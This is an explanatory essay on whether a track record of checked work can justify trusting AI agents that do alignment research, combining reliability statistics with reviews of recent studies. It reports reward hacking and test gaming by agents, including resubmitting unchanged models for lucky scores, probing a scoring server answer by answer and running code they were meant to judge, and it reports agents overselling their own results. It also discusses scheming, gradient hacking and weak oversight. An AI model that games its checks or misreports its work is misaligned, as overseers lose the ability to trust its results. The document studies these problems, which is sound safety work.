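# Accumulating a Track Record Before Trusting Automated Alignment Researchers

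## What it means to trust an automated alignment researcher

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that does this research by proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up the results. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build one. Jan Leike, who then co-led the team, described the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would hand as many of its tasks as possible to an automated system, then ask that system how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Agents now do some of this work, but when to rely on their findings is much less settled.

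### A method that reduces deception

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents, built on Anthropic's model, to reduce ten common faults of language models. One was deception, which the study defines as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The agents surveyed the literature, wrote training programs, applied each program to a small open model for about half an hour and received a score on MASK, a public benchmark of lying under pressure. They repeated this for up to two days. The best method also reduced deception on DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents never saw, and in automated conversations designed to provoke lying. It still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

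A developer deciding whether to train its next model this way would have respectable but incomplete evidence. Chen and colleagues required the unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as MASK. They treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure may not affect. They also did not test whether the gain survives extensive further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell by roughly ten points, but the drop passed the study's capability check because the test was too small to distinguish it from chance.

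A developer could investigate each of these gaps for one method. But the agents proposed 1,601 methods across the study, far more than people could rerun, and the agent that invented each method also wrote the paper describing it.

### A result, a class of tasks, a researcher

A developer who tests the deception method on its own models and then adopts it is trusting one result. That trust rests on the tests, so it would be just as justified if the method had come from a student or a random search. The tests don't justify trusting the next method.

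Trust in a class of tasks goes further. The developer accepts most of what the agents produce on one kind of job, such as raising a benchmark score without harming other abilities, and checks only a sample, because earlier outputs of the same kind held up. Trust in the researcher as a whole goes further still. It covers the agents' judgement about which faults to look for, what an experiment implies and whether the next model is safe, even where nobody has tested that judgement.

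People would not need to trust an automated alignment researcher as a whole if they could check every result easily and conclusively. A computer-verified proof, for example, is equally valid whoever wrote it. The researcher's reliability matters when there are too many results to check, or when no available check would settle whether a result is correct.

The volume of AI agent activity is already a problem for human review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from the companies' own disclosures that less than 0.01% of agent activity inside OpenAI and Anthropic reaches dedicated human safety review. That figure covers only review for harmful behaviour, and there is little public data on how much of the agents' research anyone checks for quality. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports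 that current systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a check.

### Levels of automation

Pistillo and colleagues use one of several scales that describe how much of the research AI systems do. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close human direction. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at that level or above. At a higher level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic estimates that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

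Autonomy scales can hide who decides whether a result is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research agents, places The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from idea to written paper, at level 4 on a scale of operational autonomy. Another survey, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), places it at level 2 because people still have the authority to verify and accept its output.

A scale that sorts research by what people check is more useful for questions of trust. Irving, Korbak and Hilton distinguish three levels of automated safety research in *Automation collapse* and mention a fourth.

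| Level | What the AI system contributes | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details within a safety method that people wrote | Their confidence that the details cannot undermine the method |
| 2 | The method itself | Test results from systems trained with the method |
| 3 | The method, new experiments and the reasoning behind them | Their own reading of the method and reasoning, as well as test results |
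| 4 | The same | The AI system's ability to know when it is right |

Irving and colleagues argue that level 2 reduces to level 1. If all the confidence in an AI-written method comes from a known set of tests, the tests are in effect a human-written safety method and need the same justification as any other. The deception experiment is close to level 2. A developer who relies on it is mostly relying on MASK, DeceptionBench and the audits, and a long run of similar successes would mainly show that the agents are good at passing tests like these. Irving and colleagues leave level 4, trust in the researcher as a whole, out of their analysis because they think it needs more capable systems than plans for automated alignment usually start with.

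### From Agent N to Agent N+1

Those plans nonetheless tend towards level 4. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, model the process as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last:

1. Developers confirm that the first, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
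2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1.
3. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

The hope is that each step is small enough for Agent N to manage the research the next step requires. The estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning that assessments giving a probability of 90% turn out right about nine times in ten.

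Trust in the researcher enters the plan at step 4. Bowkis and colleagues note that if Agent N+1 will do alignment research itself, the assessment must cover a second probability, that people will be able to judge its research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. An agent could pass on the first count and fail on the second, for example if it has no hidden aims but makes mistakes that neither it nor its reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside to concentrate on this case, in which the developer deploys a misaligned system while believing it is safe.

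People have a smaller role in the plan as N grows. Early on, agents optimise against metrics and generate tests, while people choose the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents invent the metrics and write more and more of the assessments, and people judge the results much as a funding body judges the results of its grants. The handover comes when AI systems do most of the research and the safety of that research no longer depends on human review.

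### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How far people can check an agent's work depends heavily on the task. Bowkis and colleagues borrow the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Leike discussed in 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

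Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. Fuzzy tasks are harder to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues identify two such tasks that are central to any safety assessment. The first is judging how much proxies such as honesty tests reveal. Researchers need these proxies because they cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. The second is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated, which means they tend to occur together because the studies share a model, a method or an assumption. Treating ten such studies as independent makes the conclusion look far better supported than it is.

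A single project usually contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. In the deception experiment, computing the MASK score was crisp, but deciding whether MASK captures the kind of deception that matters in a deployed model was fuzzy, and people did that part when they designed the study. Experimenters often choose crisp problems on purpose. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of an earlier experiment, says that the company picked a problem with one objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

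### Judging the work and judging its source

When work is hard to judge directly, people often judge it by its source. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith calls judging the work itself output-focused evaluation and judging how it was produced process-focused evaluation. For example, a physicist can read a string theory textbook and assess its claims, while someone without the training can ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

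Most real judgements mix the two. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it. The same story from a superintelligence would deserve less belief, since it could easily make the story up. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague was trying to get things right. They have less reason to assume this of an AI agent, so they have to rely more on evaluating its output.

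A track record turns output-focused evidence into process-focused evidence. People check the outputs they can, then infer how the agent performs on the ones they can't. Carlsmith illustrates this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only levels 1 and 2. They train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about how it will do on level 3. He adds that the method fails if the system is deliberately managing what people see.

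Carlsmith also distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science in that experiments constrain the ideas, and a disputed interpretation usually leads to a further prediction that someone can test. One of his examples is the finding that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its cheating without removing it. Conceptual research deals with questions that people can't settle by experiment or formal proof when they need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts early proposals for supervising AI through debate, attempts to define agency, and overall safety strategies as conceptual research.

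Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual from empirical research by how the work can be evaluated, whatever kind of thinking it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. The distinction also differs from the one between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Whether an experiment was well designed is a fuzzy question even within empirical research, though later experiments may answer it.

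Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that people can automate empirical alignment research first, then use large amounts of it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because turning even a large body of sound experiments into a safety assessment requires a fuzzy judgement. Carlsmith accepts that such an assessment is partly conceptual, but they disagree about how much of that conceptual work people can still do themselves. The more of it agents do, the more people have to trust the agents' judgement.

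### What goes into a track record

A track record consists of a researcher's past outputs and predictions, including failures, that someone has since checked for correctness. An output is checked when someone other than its author has tested it, for instance by running the deception method on a different model.

A resolved prediction is a forecast that was recorded in advance and whose outcome is now known. Chen and colleagues nearly collected these. Their agents had to describe each method in a paper that the system froze before any results came in, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. But the papers contained no expected scores. If each agent had also recorded how much it expected its method to help, the study would have produced many resolved predictions.

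The rest of the record consists of observed failures. Monitoring in the same study caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Such a count depends on the detector as well as the researcher. Claude Opus 4.8 both confirmed the suspected cases and powered the agents, so it could share their blind spots.

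Nobody has settled how much of this evidence would be enough. Alignment researchers interviewed by the magazine Transformer for *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean. Meanwhile, Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

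With so little time, it matters how quickly a record can accumulate. The first question is whether a record requires serial delay, which is time that must pass, however many workers there are, because one step cannot start or finish before another. Chen and colleagues suggest that some failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days, which would be one source of serial delay. The second question is whether parallel labour, the simultaneous work of many people or many copies of an AI system, can replace that time. A thousand copies could watch a thousand five-day runs at once and learn far more than one copy watching one run, but they would still wait five days for the first result.

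## How much a run of checked work can prove

Suppose reviewers check 300 outputs from an automated alignment researcher and find no serious faults, meaning errors large enough to change what a developer would conclude from the work. The rate of serious faults is probably low but may not be zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate consistent with this record, but if its assumptions don't hold, even a long record can be weaker evidence than it looks.

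### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that any one output has a serious fault. If the outputs are independent and the checks miss nothing, the probability that all n outputs are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean outputs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty.

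Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The upper limit it gives is often higher than people expect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a hypothetical new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. By the rule, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, or twelve times the old rate.

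A clean run of any length is still consistent with an average of about three serious faults in the next run of the same length. This matters when a decision relies on many outputs. A developer who uses 10,000 outputs and accepts a 10% chance that at least one has a serious fault needs a fault rate no higher than about 1 in 100,000. Showing that takes 300,000 clean outputs. One serious fault among 300 outputs raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the reviewers would need about 170 more clean outputs to bring it back to 1%.

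### What people knew beforehand

The rule of three uses only the count, but people usually know something about the fault rate before the count begins. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible fault rates, and then update it on the evidence. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues start from the old agent's rate of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.11%, far lower than the rule of three's limit of 1.8%.

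Most of that improvement comes from the prior, which rests on long experience with a similar drug. A new AI agent may have no predecessor similar enough to provide such a prior. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the comparable case of a software development method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

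After 300 clean outputs, the same reasoning gives a 99.7% chance that the next output is clean, but only about a 50% chance that the next 300 all are. Littlewood and Strigini derived a similar result for running time. They showed that, without prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

Even when the prior is weak, the upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the best estimate of that rate. A safety team could make the same mistake if a monitor with no known false alarms flagged an agent. If the team assumed the highest false-alarm rate that fits the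 record, it would be too quick to dismiss the warning.

### Faults that the checks miss

So far the checks have been perfect. Let d be the probability that a check catches a serious fault when there is one. Reviewers then find faults at the rate pd, so a clean run limits pd to about 3/n, and the limit on p itself becomes

p ≤ 3/(nd)

If reviewers catch half of all serious faults, 300 clean outputs put the fault rate below 2%. If they catch one in ten, the limit is 10%, and if they catch one in a hundred, the record proves nothing. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study reports zero harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing the harms of treatments, gives two questions to ask about such a report, one of which is how thorough the detection methods were.

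The correction also applies to records that contain failures. Monitoring in the study by Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. If it caught half of the cheating, the true rate was nearly 5%.

A single value of d hides differences between kinds of fault. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of coding errors but only 5% of mistaken judgements about what an experiment implies. A clean run of 300 then supports an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of coding errors, but only 20% on the rate of mistaken judgements. Coding errors are crisp faults, while mistaken judgements are fuzzy ones, which matter most in a safety assessment.

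There are also reasons to expect d to fall as automation proceeds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An agent might start with visible faults in 5% of its outputs and invisible ones in 2%. Training could eliminate the visible faults, making the record spotless while the invisible 2% remained. This could happen without any deliberate deception by the agent, and such deception would lower d further.

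Some errors escape review because no human would make them. One example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer who has only checked people's work may not think to look at the file name.

More outputs can also lower d, because reviewers with more to read may read less carefully. If the number of outputs rises from 300 to 1,500 while d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, nd stays at 150, and the larger run proves no more than the smaller one.

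### Errors that come together

The rule of three also assumes that the outputs are independent. Outputs from one model using one method are closer to repeated readings from one thermometer, which will agree even if the thermometer is wrong because they share the same error.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the correlation between faults in any two outputs is r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The variance of an average measures how far it tends to stray from the true value. For n independent outputs it is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one output. With correlation, each pair of outputs adds a shared part, and the variance becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The outputs therefore carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

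effective n ≈ n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 300 outputs count as about ten. If all ten are clean, the upper bound on the fault rate is 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent outputs. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, slightly too high for so short a run.) Adding more outputs hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows, so even a million outputs would count as about ten.

The formula is an approximation. It describes the variance of an average, and the true limit for a clean run depends on how the errors are linked as well as on r. Two cases with r = 0.1 and 300 clean outputs show how much this matters:

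- Each body of research has its own fault rate, and these rates vary smoothly around an average (following a beta distribution). The clean run puts the average below about 9%. Ten times as many outputs would lower this to about 6%.
- There is a one-in-ten chance that all the outputs stand or fall together, and otherwise they are independent. The clean run puts the fault rate below only 50%, and more outputs don't lower it at all. With a fault rate of 50%, linked outputs would all be sound half the time, so a clean run would still occur in 5% of cases.

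Reliability engineers have studied the problem without settling on one value of r. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found situations in which a system that had never failed deserved less confidence than one that had failed a few times. This can happen because tests that merely repeated one another could also produce an unbroken run of successes.

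Using different researchers reduces the correlation less than one might hope. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. But different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

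This could happen without the programmers copying one another. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, an alignment research question that misleads one company's model would be more likely than an average question to mislead another's.

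### Repairing faults as they appear

A real record will contain failures, and developers will try to fix their causes. The rule of three fits such a record poorly because the automated researcher keeps changing. Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit for this situation in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996).

In the model, a program starts with N faults. Each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, λ, and engineers remove it the first time it causes one. Removing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others. For a research agent, a fault could be a bad habit, such as revealing a test's purpose in file names, and exposure could be the number of projects the agent has completed.

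1. The probability that a fault has survived t projects without showing itself is e^(−λt).
2. A fault can cause future failures only if it has survived, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t projects is λe^(−λt).
3. This contribution is small for common faults, which engineers have probably already found, and for rare ones, which seldom cause failures. Setting its derivative, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), to zero shows that the peak is at λ = 1/t, a fault that appears about once in t projects.
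4. At the peak the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most N/(et).

For example, if an agent starts with 20 faults and completes 1,000 projects, its expected failure rate is at most 20/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.7% per project. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing how common each fault was or how many have been found so far.

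Missed failures weaken this limit in the same way they weaken the rule of three. If people notice each failure with probability d, they find a fault at the rate dλ, and the limit becomes N/(det). Bishop and Bloomfield reach an equivalent result for systems in which engineers need to see several failures to identify the cause. If they need five, the limit is five times as high.

They compared the theory with records from experimental programs, two published sets of failure data and a family of telephone exchanges. In the long run, the average time between failures generally stayed above the predicted minimum, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. In one exception, a failure in the experimental programs came much too early because of a botched repair. In another, the telephone exchanges appear to have become less reliable when engineers installed them at new sites, where different patterns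 of use could trigger faults that had not appeared before. The exchanges had only just begun to run under the conditions that could reveal those faults. Similarly, under the theory, when an agent moves to a new kind of research, its old projects don't count as evidence against faults that only the new kind can reveal.

Two of the theory's assumptions are hard to meet for AI agents. The first is that N can be estimated. Software engineers can estimate it from the length of a program, but there is no comparable method for counting a language model's bad habits. If the agent in the example had 200 faults instead of 20, the limit would be about 7%.

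The other assumption is that a repair changes nothing else. Correcting a line of code often comes close to this, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the original failure. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a new fault introduced by a repair matters little once the system has had enough further exposure. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious about safety-critical systems, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage in the meantime. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

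Self-driving car software changes often, and engineers have tried to avoid collecting evidence from scratch after each update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over evidence from before a change, provided there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement. Finding grounds to believe that retraining had improved a research agent would itself be alignment research.

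### Proving that failures are very rare

Safety engineers reached the practical limits of this kind of proof decades ago. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no prior knowledge of a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

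Removing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

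Other kinds of evidence did not fill the gap either. If a trusted method produced the program and the program then passed a long test, Littlewood and Strigini would be more confident in it than either fact alone would justify, but not dramatically more. The method's good record gives a fairly weak prior, and a test of feasible length adds little to it.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight:

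| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli concluded that testing copies in parallel was hopeless for aircraft systems, because their cost rarely allowed more than ten copies. AI agents are far cheaper to copy. A million copies would reduce the expected test time to a little over a year, which makes this the best case for parallel labour. But it works only if someone can tell when a copy has failed. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it, and for alignment research the difference can be much greater.

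They found an exception for systems that act rarely and that people can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 16 days. Overall safety assessments are also rare, since a developer might need one for each new model, but the exception doesn't cover them because nobody can test one in a tenth of a second.

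Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could combine several moderately reliable programs into one very reliable system. If three programs each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, a majority vote among them would be wrong about three times in a trillion. But that independence is hard to prove. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Experiments can detect a strong link between failures, but they can't establish independence to the degree this calculation requires.

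Later work has not removed these limits. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on the machine-learning components of self-driving cars, still describes counting miles driven as an impractical way to prove that catastrophic failures are rare. Regulators have mostly responded by requiring developers to prove less. The avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show that a system had met one. British nuclear guidelines used numbers but did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms.

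*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* attributes to Bishop and colleagues a newer approach, in which a system is deployed in stages. Its makers begin with limited use, conservatively estimate the probability that it will operate safely over a fixed period ahead, and expand its use as evidence accumulates. This suits a possibly scheming AI system less well than it suits cars, because a car company can limit the harm from an early failure by putting only a few cars on the road, whereas the AI system's first serious failure might be irrecoverable.

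### Ten papers and one assumption

Even a perfect record of individual outputs would not guarantee a sound safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory about what drives the behaviour of AI agents. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail together, and someone who treated the papers as independent would put the probability of scheming far too low.

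Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. If the theory is right, an agent that isn't scheming always produces a reassuring result, and a scheming agent does so half the time. Ten reassuring results then reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case both kinds of agent would produce reassuring results every time. After the same ten results, the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times as high.

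More papers of the same kind cannot bring the probability of scheming below 9%, because even a thousand of them would not change the 10% chance that the theory is wrong. Investigating the theory itself would do more good. If that work reduced the chance that the theory is wrong to 5%, the probability of scheming would fall to just under 5%.

This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. Each can be correct up to its stated uncertainty, and reviewers who reran every experiment would find nothing wrong, because the error is in how someone combined the papers. A track record of checked papers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can write an overall safety assessment. The relevant record would be its earlier assessments, but a developer produces only about one per generation of models. After five correct assessments in a row, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives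 someone with no other information a one-in-seven chance that the sixth is wrong.

Human researchers can share mistaken assumptions, as physicists once did about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents, which may have the same weights and training data. The agents may also have learned the same bias from a shared reward model, which scores their answers during training. The people who review the agents' work share biases as well, and the whole field may rely on the same concepts and methods.

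People could allow for the links between papers if they knew all of them. Some are easy for a reviewer to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique. Others are hidden, and Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers in them are correlated. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, every paper that had ruled this out as beyond current models would become unreliable at once. A low correlation in the past therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in the future.

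One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the links easier to trace. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Another response is to draw the dependencies in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how the probability of each claim depends on others. Reviewers can then dispute the links it shows, though it can include only those that somebody has thought of.

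### What more copies can improve

Combining the corrections for missed faults and correlation shows how differently extra labour affects the terms. All the records below are clean, and the limits are approximate.

| Checked outputs (n) | Correlation (r) | Share of faults caught (d) | Fault rate is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 53% |
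| 300,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 4% |

Running copies in parallel increases n, provided that checking keeps pace. It also increases t, the exposure in Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. If a thousand copies complete a thousand projects at once and developers then repair every fault that appeared, the limit is the same as if one copy had done the projects in sequence. Finding any new faults introduced by the repairs would take another round of exposure.

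Running more copies of the same agent does not lower the correlation r. In the table, producing a thousand times as many outputs improves the limit by one percentage point, while reducing r to 0.01 improves it by 45. Lowering r takes research that uses different models, methods or assumptions, so that it could fail for different reasons. Separate teams can do this in parallel, but the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests they will still share some errors.

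Extra reviewers raise d only if they notice different things. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the serious faults will together catch 75%. Two copies of one model may catch little more than one copy does.

Developers need rough estimates of both d and r before they can raise d or lower r, and a clean record provides neither. They can estimate d by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. A shared assumption is harder to measure, because the papers that depend on it will remain consistent with each other until outside evidence shows that it is false.

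## What checks of automated alignment research have found so far

The published evidence is recent and comes from a handful of studies. Agents have done well where an experimenter could score their work within hours, but badly on open-ended research questions. They have also often described their own work too favourably.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, who described OpenAI's plan in 2023. In the study, nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising a future AI system that knows more than they do.

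The student and the teacher were small open models, with 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Their main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling.

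Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Because the agents could invent new methods while the people tuned existing ones, the comparison doesn't show what the same two people would have invented with 800 hours.

The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, and the server always used the same test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The winner's score on such data tends to be too high, because luck helps decide which method wins. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked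 out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

For this reason, the trials outside the original setting are better evidence than the 0.97 result. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to new kinds of data, adjusting settings without changing the methods themselves.

| Trial | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to mathematics problems | PGR 0.94 | PGR 0.75 |
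| Judging computer code | PGR 0.47 | Made results worse |

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. According to the full report, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the record of 0.97, although Anthropic's summary of the study calls it the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore shows little about whether the winning method would work in production. The researchers suspect that they read the larger model's preferences too crudely, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

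On mathematics and code, the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the student to choose it. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. They also tested the methods on harder held-out questions to catch any that merely fitted the training data, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still passed. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people have to inspect the methods as well as the results.

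In this study, people could still understand and verify the agents' solutions, and Wen and colleagues report that this took far less time than inventing the solutions would have. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results, because the agents' methods could then become too strange for people to follow.

The study also gives some direct evidence about correlated errors. When the researchers gave all nine agents the same starting instructions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Giving each agent a different direction, even a vague one, kept their ideas varied and led to higher scores. This suggests that copies of a model need outside direction to pursue different ideas.

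### Ten common faults

In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents worked on each of the ten faults separately, trying to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so the overall score was zero if performance on any benchmark did not improve.

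| Fault | Gap closed | Size of the larger test model, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the real goal) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
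| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims that the source does not support) | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to the larger models, four of which came from a different model family, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report that, in a separate week-long experiment, agents also reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

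For the larger models, they chose whichever leading method did best on the unseen benchmark, so that benchmark could no longer provide an unbiased test of the chosen method. They therefore relied on Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and length of conversation, although the audit covered only ten faults, which is a small sample.

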